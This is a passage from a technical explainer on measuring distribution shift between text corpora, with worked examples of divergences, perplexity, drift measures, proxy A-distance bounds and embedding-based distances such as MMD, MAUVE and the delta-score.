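The KL divergence here is 0.5 × log₂(2.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) = 0.661 + 0 − 0.264, or about 0.397 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, but not in this symmetrical example.

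The divergence is infinite when a word occurs in the target but never in the source, because Q(w) is then zero. This would happen if the source were instead a sample of ten words in which "battery" and "price" occur five times each and "story" never does. Smoothing makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the amount of smoothing. Adding 1 to each source count gives 0.147 bits, while adding 0.01 gives 1.31 bits.

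Rényi divergence generalises the formula with a parameter α, which can be any non-negative number except 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ P(w)^α Q(w)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, the result approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues set α to 0.99, which gives 0.393 bits for the table above. With α below 1, a word missing from the source adds zero to the sum, so the result stays finite as long as the corpora share at least one word. Smoothing still matters because the result can be very large, as with the ten-word source without "story", where it is 31.9 bits.

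Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each corpus with an equal mixture of the two:

M = ½(P + Q)

D_JS(P,Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M)

The mixture contains every word that either corpus contains, so no division by zero can occur. For the table above, M is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). Each corpus is 0.096 bits from M, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.096 bits. With the ten-word source it is 0.118 bits, without any smoothing. The measure is symmetric and runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 bit for corpora with no words in common. It suits short, irregular texts. *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (2016), which compares tweets under two opposing hashtags, uses it because a word on Twitter is so likely to be missing from one side.

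The number is also the average amount of information that one randomly drawn word gives about which corpus it came from, as Shade and Altmann (2023) explain in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*. At 0.096 bits, a single word gives little information, though a whole review may give a great deal. The total can be broken down by word, as *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) explains. In the example, "battery" and "story" contribute 0.048 bits each and "price" contributes nothing.

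Choices made before the calculation also affect this figure. If stop words made up half of each corpus and had the same frequencies in both, including them would halve the divergence to 0.048 bits. Some researchers also weight the mixture by corpus size. Gerlach and colleagues warn against this when comparing several divergences, because each ratio of sizes gives a different measure.

### Vocabulary overlap

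A cruder approach ignores frequencies and asks which words occur at all. If V_S and V_T are the sets of words in the source and the target, the overlap used by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues is the share of the target vocabulary that also occurs in the source:

overlap = |V_S ∩ V_T| / |V_T|

This measures similarity, so it falls as the corpora become less alike. It is 1 for the three-word table, where every word occurs in both corpora and only the frequencies differ.

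Overlap also depends on corpus size, since a larger source contains more distinct words and so covers more of any target. Shade and Altmann analyse a related measure, the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of the two texts' distinct words that appear in both. They show that it stays above zero for texts of unequal length, even if both are very long and come from the same source. For instance, if the longer text has twice as many distinct words as the shorter one, at most half of the distinct words can be shared, so the distance is at least 0.5.

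They also tested the measures on books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. Two books by the same author had a smaller Jaccard distance than two by different authors in about 80 per cent of comparisons. Two books from the same period had a smaller distance than two from different periods in only about 60 per cent. Jensen-Shannon divergence distinguished books well by author, subject and period, and was much less affected than Jaccard distance by differences in text length.

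### The divergence between samples of the same text

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical word frequencies. A rare word may appear twice in one and not at all in the other by chance. These differences do not cancel out, because a divergence cannot be negative and every difference in frequency adds to it. The measured divergence is therefore above zero even when there is no shift.

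For a limited vocabulary in which every word recurs, the expansion in Gerlach and colleagues implies a baseline Jensen-Shannon divergence of roughly 0.36 × V/N bits, where V is the number of distinct words and N the number of running words in each sample. With 10,000 distinct words and a million running words, this is about 0.004 bits. Without a limit on the vocabulary, new rare words keep appearing as the sample grows, and the baseline falls much more slowly. In their simulations with realistic English frequencies, two samples of about 100,000 words (the length of 500 reviews of 200 words each) from the same distribution had a divergence of about 0.1 bits, as large as in the three-word example. Even for Google's collection of digitised books, with around a billion words per year of publication, chance accounted for about 10 per cent of the measured divergence between years.

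They suggest a related measure that gives more weight to frequent words, whose frequencies are easier to estimate. Its baseline halves when the sample doubles. However, it is less sensitive to rare words, which can change the conclusion. For example, the usual Jensen-Shannon divergence shows that English changed less between 1850 and 1900 than between 1900 and 1950, but the related measure shows the opposite. Altmann, Dias and Gerlach (2016), in *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts*, show that words in a specific range of frequencies dominate each measure in this family.

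One way to estimate the baseline is to pool the two corpora, draw two random samples of the original sizes and compute their divergence. However, drawing single words at random doesn't account for how words cluster within texts. For example, a review that mentions a battery once is likely to mention it again.

Splitting a corpus in two by whole texts keeps this clustering of words. In *Corpus similarity and homogeneity via word frequency*, Kilgarriff and Salkie tested five varieties of English from the British National Corpus, using 200 samples of 5,000 words from each. They randomly divided each variety's samples into two halves, compared the frequencies of its 5,000 most common words, and repeated this ten times. Their measure was a chi-square statistic divided by its degrees of freedom, which would be about 1 if the writers had picked words at random. Halves of the same variety scored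 between 4.5 and 6.0, so clustering has a large effect on the measure.

The within-variety scores also served as baselines for judging which differences were worth attention. Two kinds of non-fiction scored 5.4 against each other, hardly more than the 5.1 and 4.5 they scored against themselves. Speech and fiction scored 35.4, far above either baseline.

The same procedure gives a corrected Jensen-Shannon divergence. Split the source at random into halves S₁ and S₂ and the target into T₁ and T₂, with all four parts the same size, and compute

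excess = D_JS(S₁,T₁) − ½ [D_JS(S₁,S₂) + D_JS(T₁,T₂)]

If the parts from different corpora are 0.12 bits apart and the two baselines are 0.05 and 0.07, subtracting the baselines' average leaves an excess of 0.06 bits. Repeating the split shows how much this result varies. The parts must be equal in size because a baseline from large samples would be too small for a comparison of small ones. The subtraction is only approximate, since chance does not add the same amount when the distributions differ.

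It also helps to report the two baselines separately, because a varied corpus, such as one covering many product categories, differs from itself more than a narrow one does. Kilgarriff and Salkie caution that comparing a varied corpus with a uniform one can be meaningless without this information. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) extends the idea by measuring the variety within a corpus from hundreds of random parts. *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) reports that averaging over 200 comparisons of 20,000-word chunks gives scores that do not change significantly with the size of the corpus. Using chunks of a fixed size keeps the baseline constant, but chunks from the same corpus still differ from one another.

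### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Its cross-entropy on a text of N words is

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | earlier words)

and its perplexity is 2^H. Both are low when the model predicts the text well. To use them as measures of shift, a researcher trains the model on the source and applies it to the target.

The simplest language model uses only word frequencies and ignores the earlier words. Its cross-entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the target's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the target is. In the three-word example this is 0.397 + 1.485 = 1.882 bits, a perplexity of 3.69. A model with the target's own frequencies would still have a perplexity of 2.80. Perplexity is therefore not a divergence, because its value when source and target match depends on the target's entropy.

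As a result, a shifted text can have a lower perplexity under the source model than the source itself. The source in the table has an entropy of 1.485 bits. If a target consisted of 80 per cent "story", 10 per cent "price" and 10 per cent "battery", the source model's cross-entropy on it would be 1.21 bits, because the target uses "story" more often and the model already gives that word a high probability.

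One remedy is to train a second model on the target and subtract the source model's score from the target model's. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues report that machine translation researchers use this difference, H_T(s) − H_S(s), for a source sentence s, where H_T comes from the target model and H_S from the source model. A low value means that the sentence resembles the target, which makes it a good candidate for training. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues left the measure out of their own experiments because earlier work had found it ineffective for classification.

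Perplexity has an advantage over word counts because a model that uses the preceding words is sensitive to their order. However, a model pretrained on much of the web may predict the target well even if it differs greatly from the source. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's word frequencies come from broad pretraining text that mixes the example's source and target equally, and 10 per cent come from the source. The gap between its cross-entropy on the target and on the source is then 0.037 bits, compared with 0.397 for a model trained on the source alone. Real pretrained models do not average frequencies like this, but their perplexity also partly reflects how familiar a text is from pretraining. A small model trained only on the source gives a cleaner comparison, though it predicts language less well.

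### Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift

Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, use three measures to compare a single text x with the source. The measures distinguish differences in subject, grammar and the meaning of words, which a single divergence combines. They also apply to individual texts rather than whole corpora, which is useful to someone monitoring a classifier who may want a warning about one incoming text.

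**Vocabulary drift** is the cross-entropy of the text's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections, without stop words) under their frequencies in the source:

−(1/n) Σ log P_source(w)

Here n is the number of content words in the text. With the source frequencies above and base-2 logarithms, a review whose content words are "story", "story" and "price" scores 1.25 bits, and one with "battery", "battery" and "price" scores 2.13. The measure treats words with similar meanings as different words, so replacing "dog" with "beagle" changes the score.

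**Structural drift** replaces each word with its part of speech. A model learns from the source how likely each tag is after the four tags before it, and the measure is its cross-entropy on the text's tags:

−(1/n) Σ log P_source(tagᵢ | the four previous tags)

Here n is the total number of tags in the text. Two sentences about unrelated subjects can have the same sequence of tags and therefore the same score.

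**Semantic drift** measures how far words are used in new senses, such as "sick" as a term of praise. For each content word in the text, Chang and colleagues use pretrained RoBERTa to get the word's embeddings in the text and in the source. They calculate the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the two sets of embeddings, then average over the content words. Comparing each word only with itself reduces the influence of vocabulary and grammar, but misses changes in meaning that do not come from single words.

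They tested the measures on three collections in English:

- Amazon reviews from 43 product categories, with up to 100,000 reviews per category and equal numbers of positive and negative ones.
- Amazon reviews from each year from 2001 to 2015, balanced by category and sentiment, with 33,000 training reviews a year.
- MNLI, with five training genres of about 77,000 examples each and ten test genres of about 2,000 each.

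They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model of about 123 million parameters on each training category, year or genre, making four passes through the data. For MNLI, they did five separate runs per genre. They then tested each model on the other categories or genres, or on later years.

To predict accuracy from drift, they fitted a logistic regression on labelled source examples that were not in the model's training set. The regression uses an example's drift scores to estimate the probability that the model will classify it correctly. The average of these probabilities over the target texts is the predicted accuracy. The method needs no target labels, but it assumes that drift is related to errors in the target in the same way as in the source.

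They scored the forecasts in two ways. The first is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a correctly classified example ranks above a misclassified one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is the root-mean-square error in predicted accuracy, as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy will not change. The table shows both for texts outside the source, with the AUC first.

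| Measure | Categories | Years | MNLI genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.517; 98.4% | 0.528; 106.2% | 0.503; 118.8% |
| Cross-entropy of all word frequencies | 0.551; 71.4% | 0.557; 97.3% | 0.512; 96.8% |
| Distance between pretrained embeddings | 0.558; 93.6% | 0.559; 91.8% | 0.508; 107.5% |
| Vocabulary drift | 0.570; 51.8% | 0.571; 105.8% | 0.500; 81.5% |
| Structural drift | 0.575; 91.4% | 0.581; 146.1% | 0.531; 80.6% |
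| Semantic drift | 0.591; 58.4% | 0.586; 110.4% | 0.521; 79.1% |
| All three kinds of drift | 0.601; 52.4% | 0.596; 84.8% | 0.531; 81.0% |
| Distance between fine-tuned embeddings | 0.822; 81.9% | 0.834; 236.7% | 0.683; 141.9% |

The three measures together predicted accuracy better than any earlier measure on all three collections, with an average error 16.8 per cent lower than that of the best earlier measure. Combining them mainly improves reliability. Vocabulary drift alone did slightly better than the combination across categories, as did semantic drift alone on MNLI, but across years each of the three on its own predicted accuracy less well than assuming no change.

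The improvement is small in absolute terms because there was little loss to predict. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.04 points across categories, 0.20 across years and 1.83 across genres, and in many cases it rose. Judging from these averages and the reported spread, predicting no change would typically be off by about 1.5, 0.6 and 3.4 points. The three measures reduce this error to roughly 0.8, 0.5 and 2.8 points. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about shifts that cause large losses.

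All the measures that do not depend on the fine-tuned model ranked individual texts poorly. Even the combination reached only 0.601 at best, too low to pick out the texts that a classifier will get wrong. Embeddings from the fine-tuned model ranked texts far better but predicted accuracy badly, so ranking texts and predicting accuracy need different measures. The weak result for Jensen-Shannon divergence should be interpreted with caution, because one review contains too few words for a stable frequency distribution. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found that the same divergence, measured between whole corpora, was a strong baseline for predicting losses in performance.

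Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the semantic measure may have an unfair advantage because it uses the same pretrained model that they fine-tuned for the tasks. The three kinds of drift are also correlated with each other, with correlations ranging from 0.10 to 0.50.

### What word counts miss

Word frequencies ignore order. A corpus that repeats "not good, just cheap" and one that repeats "not cheap, just good" have a divergence of zero, because the two phrases contain the same words. Structural drift does not reveal the difference either, because "good" and "cheap" are both adjectives and the sequence of tags is the same. Counting pairs of adjacent words would reveal it, but would require a much larger vocabulary and raise the baseline.

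A word's frequency also doesn't show whether its meaning differs between corpora. Kilgarriff accepts that a frequency list counts the bank of a river together with a bank that holds money, but replies that the surrounding words will reveal the difference, since one corpus will contain "grassy" more often and the other "account". He also hypothesises that every linguistic difference between corpora has some effect on their word frequencies. This is plausible for large corpora on different subjects, but less so for slang in short comments, where few of the words around "sick" may indicate its meaning.

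Changed labelling leaves no such trace under strict concept shift, where p(x) stays the same. In the worked example from the first section, the presence or absence of the word gives a distribution with two outcomes, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the source can be set beside the change in accuracy:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0 |
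| Change in accuracy | −0.06 | +0.025 | −0.30 |

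## Comparing two corpora with classifiers and embeddings

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much a single word indicates about which corpus it came from. A domain classifier extends this to whole texts. A researcher takes equal numbers of source and target texts, labels each source text 0 and each target text 1, trains a classifier on some of them and measures its error rate e on the rest. The classifier does not use the task's own labels, such as positive and negative. If source and target texts come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing, so e is about 0.5. If no source text resembles any target text, e can fall to 0.

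The classifier can use any pattern it can represent. In the earlier example of "not good, just cheap" and "not cheap, just good", a classifier that only counts words has an error of 0.5, while one that uses word order can reach 0.

The error must be measured on held-out texts, because a large neural network can memorise which corpus each training text belongs to. The two classes must also be equal in size, or the researcher must average their separate error rates. Otherwise, with nine source texts for every target text, a classifier that always predicts "source" has an error of 0.10 even if there is no shift.

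### Proxy A-distance

The proxy A-distance converts this error into a number that grows with the shift. Two scalings are in use:

2(1 − 2e), which runs from 0 to 2

1 − 2e, which runs from 0 to 1

An error of 0.10 gives 1.6 with the factor of 2 and 0.8 without it. A published value of 0.8 can therefore mean an error of 0.10 or 0.30, depending on whether the factor was included. The factor comes from the theory described below. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues leave it out, as do Elsahar and Gallé (2019) in *To Annotate or Not?*.

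In the worked example of covariate shift, half the source reviews contain the word, but only a fifth of the target reviews do. The best domain classifier labels a review "source" if it contains the word and "target" if it doesn't. It is wrong on 50 per cent of source reviews and 20 per cent of target reviews, so its average error is 0.35.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
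| Lowest possible error e | 0.35 | 0.4375 | 0.50 |
| 2(1 − 2e) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 − 2e | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Change in accuracy on the task | −0.06 | +0.025 | −0.30 |

The concept shift scores zero because the word is equally common in source and target. The values of 1 − 2e match the changes in the share of reviews with the word because, with the best possible domain classifier, 1 − 2e is the total variation distance between the two distributions p(x). The measure captures any change in p(x), so the label shift, which also makes the word rarer, scores above zero too. Elsahar and Gallé's statement that the measure captures only covariate shift is therefore inexact.

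A change in p(x) does not always matter to the task. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of finding names in newsgroup messages, where a "To:" field at the top may reveal which corpus a message comes from but has little to do with recognising names. To reduce this problem, they also propose a version of the measure that uses the task model's internal representations.

The proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2e), has a more convenient baseline than the word-based divergences because it averages about zero when there is no shift. In that case, if the classifier is tested on 1,000 unseen texts, its error e varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The distance therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.06 and can be slightly negative. When there is a shift, the estimate tends to be too low, because a classifier trained on a limited number of texts misses some of the differences.

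The value also depends on the type of classifier. Researchers have used linear models on word counts, recurrent networks and fine-tuned language models. A stronger model usually detects more differences between the same two corpora. Values from different papers are comparable only if the classifiers and the amounts of training data are similar.

### H-divergence and the bound on target error

As the first section explained, total variation limits the change in accuracy, but the limit is usually useless for real text. The theory behind the measure addresses this problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues set out an early version in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* and developed it further in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). They object to total variation because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because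 it takes into account every possible set of texts, including sets that no realistic classifier could pick out.

They therefore fix a class H of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers over a given vocabulary, and consider only the sets of texts that these can pick out. The H-divergence between source S and target T is

d_H(S,T) = 2 sup |Pr_S[h(x)=1] − Pr_T[h(x)=1]|

where the supremum is the largest value, or the limit of the values, over all classifiers h in H. Each h assigns 1 to some texts and 0 to the others. The H-divergence looks for the h whose share of 1s differs most between source and target, and doubles the difference. That h is also the best domain classifier in H. For two samples of equal size, the H-divergence is exactly 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest error that any classifier in H achieves on those samples, provided that H also contains the reverse of each of its classifiers.

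Finding that lowest error is computationally intractable for most useful classes of classifiers. Researchers instead train a classifier in the ordinary way and accept that its error may be higher than the minimum, which is why the distance is called a "proxy".

The bound applies to any classifier h in H, where h now labels texts for the task:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ

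The source error is the share of source texts that h labels wrongly, and it can be measured on labelled source data. The divergence term uses a richer class, HΔH. Each member of this class is built from two classifiers in H and outputs 1 on the texts where they disagree. Half the divergence is therefore the largest possible change, from source to target, in how often two classifiers in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier in H for which this sum is lowest.

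The proof takes three steps:

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target texts on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most the share of source texts on which they disagree, plus half the divergence.
3. The share of source texts on which they disagree is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

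The worked example has one binary feature, whether a word is present, so only four classifiers are possible: always positive, always negative, positive if the word is present, and positive if it is absent. The cases where any two of them disagree also follow one of these four patterns, so the two divergences are equal and the bound is easy to calculate.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
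|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half the divergence | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0 |
| λ | 0.66 | 0.575 | 0.90 |
| Bound on target error | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Actual target error | 0.36 | 0.275 | 0.60 |

All three bounds are uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1. λ is large because one word poorly predicts whether a review is positive, so even h* makes many mistakes. The concept shift has the highest λ, and it changes the bound only through λ because its divergence is zero.

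Unlabelled target texts are enough to estimate the divergence, but not λ, which includes the error of h* on the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate this error would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, they treat λ as negligible because one classifier that gives positive words positive weights and negative words negative weights should work for every product category. This assumption is plausible for most reviews, but it rests on knowledge of the task, since unlabelled reviews would look the same if it were false.

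The bound sets an upper limit on the target error. It doesn't imply that a larger divergence causes a larger loss, though people often read it that way. Under the label shift, the divergence is above zero, but the error falls from 0.30 to 0.275. The divergence also depends on the pair of classifiers in H whose disagreement changes most, which may have nothing to do with the classifier in use. A sentiment classifier that ignores product names stays just as accurate when the names change, but the divergence can still be large if other classifiers in H use them. Enlarging H can increase the divergence even when the texts and the classifier in use stay the same.

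Inserting a measured proxy A-distance into the bound does not give a guaranteed limit on the error either. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the proxy is a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the divergence over HΔH, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. The full theorem also adds a term for sampling error, which alone is about 9.7 with 5,000 unlabelled texts from each side, linear classifiers over 1,600 features and 95 per cent confidence. The researchers leave this term out of their experiments and acknowledge that they have far too little data for their bounds to produce meaningful numbers. With books and DVDs as sources and clothing as the target, the distance alone was well above one half. They use the theory to show which quantities matter rather than to forecast the error.

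### Distances between clouds of embeddings

A researcher can also compare embeddings without training a domain classifier. An encoder, usually a pretrained language model, turns each text into a vector, so each corpus becomes a set of vectors. Many encoders produce one vector per word or word fragment, and the researcher combines these into one vector for the text. For example, Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues average the vectors from the last layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

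The simplest measure is the cosine distance between the mean embeddings of the two corpora. It ignores how widely the texts are spread around each mean. It can also be misleadingly small when all embeddings share a large common component. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have the same Euclidean distance between them but a cosine distance of only about 0.005.

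Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also compares means, but first maps each embedding x to a much richer set of features φ(x):

MMD = ‖mean of φ(x) over the source − mean of φ(y) over the target‖

A kernel k(x,y) gives the similarity between two mapped points directly, without computing these features. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines which distances count as close. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them.

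CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares how the coordinates of the embeddings vary together. If C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the two clouds and d is the number of dimensions, it is

CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Moving a whole cloud without changing its shape has no effect on CORAL. A related measure, central moment discrepancy, adds up differences in the means and in several higher moments, so it responds to changes in both position and shape.

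Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one cloud into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it travels. If the clouds have the same number of points, it is the smallest average distance possible when each source point is paired with a different target point.

An example with two points per corpus shows how much these measures can disagree. Suppose half the source texts have the embedding (5, 1) and half have (5, −1). One target corpus has the same mean as the source but is more spread out, with points at (5, 3) and (5, −3). Another has the same shape as the source but a different mean, with points at (5, 5) and (5, 3).

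| | Wider target | Moved target |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between means | 0 | 0.22 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 10 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| CORAL | 4 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 4 |
| Proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2e), linear classifier | 1 | 2 |

The cosine distance does not detect the wider target, and CORAL does not detect the moved one. MMD detects both, but its values depend heavily on σ. With σ = 10, all points look similar and MMD barely detects the wider target. With σ = 0.1, no two different points count as similar, so MMD is 1.00 for both targets and can't rank them. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues tried four kernels, using their software's default width of 0.05. That width may be narrow or wide, depending on the typical distance between embeddings.

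A linear domain classifier can separate the moved target from the source with a straight line. The wider target lies on both sides of the source, so even the best line misclassifies one of the four points. A classifier with a curved boundary would separate either target from the source perfectly.

### MAUVE and the delta-score

MAUVE was originally designed to compare machine-generated text with human text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) describes how it is calculated. MAUVE divides the embedding space into cells, and the share of each corpus in each cell gives two distributions, P and Q, much like word frequencies with cells in place of words. Jensen-Shannon divergence would compare P and Q with an equal mixture of the two, but MAUVE compares them with a range of mixtures, λP + (1−λ)Q, where λ is the mixing weight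 and not the error term in the bound. For each mixture, the Kullback-Leibler divergences from P and from Q determine a point on a curve. The score is the area under that curve, so a higher MAUVE means more similar corpora.

MAUVE depends on how the points are divided into cells. If each point in the wider-target example has its own cell, source and target share no cells and MAUVE is close to 0. If there are only two cells, one for positive and one for negative second coordinates, each cell contains half of each corpus and MAUVE is 1.

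The delta-score uses a notion of centrality. In *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, Seegmiller and Preum (2023) define the depth of a text x relative to the source as

D(x,S) = 2 − average cosine distance from x to the source texts

A typical source text has a high depth and an unusual one a low depth. The delta-score is the probability that a random target text Y is at least as deep in the source as a random source text X:

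Δ = Pr[D(X,S) ≤ D(Y,S)]

For instance, machine-generated examples for natural language inference scored 0.41 when compared with human-written ones. This means that, on average, a generated example was more central than 41 per cent of the human-written examples.

With the wider target above, both target points are less central than both source points, so the delta-score is 0. Swapping source and target gives 1, because the target points are then more central than the source points. Seegmiller and Preum give the range in their later paper as 0 to 0.5, but a target that contains mostly typical source texts can score above 0.5, which also indicates a shift.

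Texts can differ greatly and still be equally central. Suppose half the source is book reviews and half is electronics reviews, and the two halves form equally compact clouds. A target of only book reviews then has a delta-score of about 0.5, even though it lacks half of the source's subject matter.

| Measure | Identical clouds | Largest shift | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between means | 0 | 2 | different spread around the same mean |
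| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0 | 1.41 | differences on a scale far from σ |
| CORAL | 0 | no limit | a cloud that moves but keeps its shape |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | no limit | none, given unlimited data |
| MAUVE | 1 | 0 | differences within a cell |
| Delta-score | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | texts that differ but are equally central |

None of these measures uses task labels, so they all share the domain classifier's blindness to strict concept shift.

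### Encoder, layer, sample size and text length

Whether a shift is detected can depend on the encoder. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared earlier and later users' chatbot prompts using embeddings from three language models. On the same comparisons, the average delta-score was 0.50 with Llama3-8B, 0.42 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 with Qwen2.5-14B. The Qwen embeddings therefore suggest a clear shift where the Llama embeddings suggest none. MAUVE varied much less between models, from 0.51 to 0.55.

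The encoder's training can also affect the comparison. In the 2023 study, Seegmiller and Preum found that the encoders that did best on standard tests of sentence similarity gave the lowest delta-scores for the generated examples. One of these encoders had been trained partly on the same generated dataset, which may have made the generated examples easier to tell apart. Replacing the cosine distance with a related distance made little difference.

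Both this later study and that of Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues use the encoder's last layer, so neither shows how much the choice of layer matters. It could matter if layers produce vectors of different lengths. If one layer's vectors were twice as long as another's but otherwise identical, cosine distance and the delta-score would stay the same, but Wasserstein distance would double and CORAL would be 16 times as large. MMD would also change unless σ doubled too. Raw Wasserstein, CORAL and MMD values are therefore comparable only when they come from the same layer of the same encoder and use the same settings.

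Small samples create apparent shifts, as they do with word frequencies. With a Gaussian kernel and no shift, the usual estimate of squared MMD averages up to 1/m + 1/n for samples of m and n texts. That gives an MMD of up to about 0.04 with 1,000 texts on each side and 0.14 with 100. CORAL is also hard to estimate from small samples because a covariance matrix for 768 dimensions, the size of DistilBERT's vectors, has about 295,000 distinct entries. Wasserstein distance is also above zero for two samples of the same corpus because their points do not coincide. Random splits again provide a baseline. When Seegmiller and Preum compared random samples of chatbot prompts, usually with 1,000 prompts on each side, MAUVE averaged 0.96 instead of 1 and the delta-score averaged 0.50.

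The delta-score varies from sample to sample, so small differences from 0.5 can be due to chance. Seegmiller and Preum recommend at least 500 texts from each corpus because repeated samples of that size gave a standard deviation of only 0.009. However, the usual formula for comparing ranks gives about 0.018 for two independent samples of 500 with no shift. Seegmiller and Preum report statistically significant shifts for three sets of automatically rewritten sentences, with scores between 0.475 and 0.479. If the standard deviation is 0.018, these scores are less than one and a half standard deviations below 0.5, which could easily be chance. The score of 0.41 for the fully generated examples is far enough from 0.5 to be convincing with either standard deviation.

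The proxy A-distance depends on text length because a longer text contains more evidence about which corpus it came from. In the three-word vocabulary from the previous section, "battery" has a frequency of 0.2 in the source and 0.5 in the target, and "story" has 0.5 in the source and 0.2 in the target. If texts were words drawn independently at random, the best domain classifier would have an error of 0.35 on texts of one word, 0.12 on texts of ten words and 0.004 on texts of fifty words. The proxy A-distance would rise from 0.60 to 1.52 and then to 1.98, while the divergence between the word frequencies would stay at 0.096 bits.

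Length can affect embeddings too, because an average over many word vectors usually varies less than an average over few. Longer texts may therefore form a tighter cloud. Two corpora with the same mix of words but different text lengths could then have the same centre but different spreads, like the source and the wider target above.

### Automatic and manual labels in Sentiment140

Embeddings can reveal a shift between a dataset's training and test texts, which users might assume match. The training set of Sentiment140, a collection of tweets from 2009, contains 1.6 million tweets that originally included emoticons. A program labelled tweets with a smiling face positive and those with a sad face negative, then removed the emoticons. The test set has 359 tweets about chosen subjects, which people labelled by hand. The two sets therefore differ in how the tweets were found and labelled.

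In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) passed tweets from both sets through six pretrained language models and took the embeddings from the last layer. They reduced each embedding to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, and plotted the distribution of each set. For five of the six models, the two sets formed visibly different clouds. The clouds overlapped somewhat for RoBERTa-base and Falcon 1B and separated clearly for GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B.

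The separation tended to be clearer in larger models. Vargas and colleagues describe this as a correlation, because the models also differ in their training text and architecture. The comparison covers only six models, and GPT-2 is an exception to the pattern. It separated the sets more clearly than Falcon 1B, although the standard version of GPT-2 is much smaller. Vargas and colleagues also describe the method as ad hoc and qualitative. It relies on looking at plots, with no score or statistical test.

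If the embeddings of two sets of tweets have different distributions, the tweets must too, because the same text always gets the same embedding. But an encoder can give different texts almost identical embeddings, so overlapping embeddings don't prove that there is no shift. A difference between the embeddings also doesn't show that the emoticon labels are wrong, since the models processed only the text of the tweets.

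To test whether the shift affected accuracy, Vargas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 of the automatically labelled tweets. It reached 84.1 per cent accuracy on the hand-labelled set. They also trained a linear classifier on GPT-2's embeddings, without fine-tuning GPT-2 itself, using 300 of the hand-labelled tweets. This reached 86.3 per cent on the other 59.

The difference of 2.2 points is modest for two sets that look so different, and its cause is uncertain because the experiment changes the texts, the labels and the training method together. The smaller training set had matching tweets, but it also had human labels, whereas an emoticon may not express the same sentiment as the words around it. The two accuracies also come from different test sets, and in a set of 59 tweets, a single tweet changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

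### Why a strong domain classifier stops ranking shifts

A model that separates two sets of tweets this easily will separate many other pairs of corpora almost perfectly. The proxy A-distances for those pairs will all be close to the maximum, so they cannot show which shift is larger.

The three-word vocabulary shows how this happens. In a milder version of the original shift, "battery" rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and "story" falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.096 bits for the original shift and 0.010 for the milder one. On texts of one word, the best domain classifier has an error of 0.35 for the original shift and 0.45 for the milder one, so the proxy A-distance also ranks the original shift as larger. On texts of 1,000 words, both errors are below 0.0001 and both distances round to 2.00. Once texts contain enough evidence to identify their corpus, any further difference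 between the corpora has almost no effect on the classifier's error.

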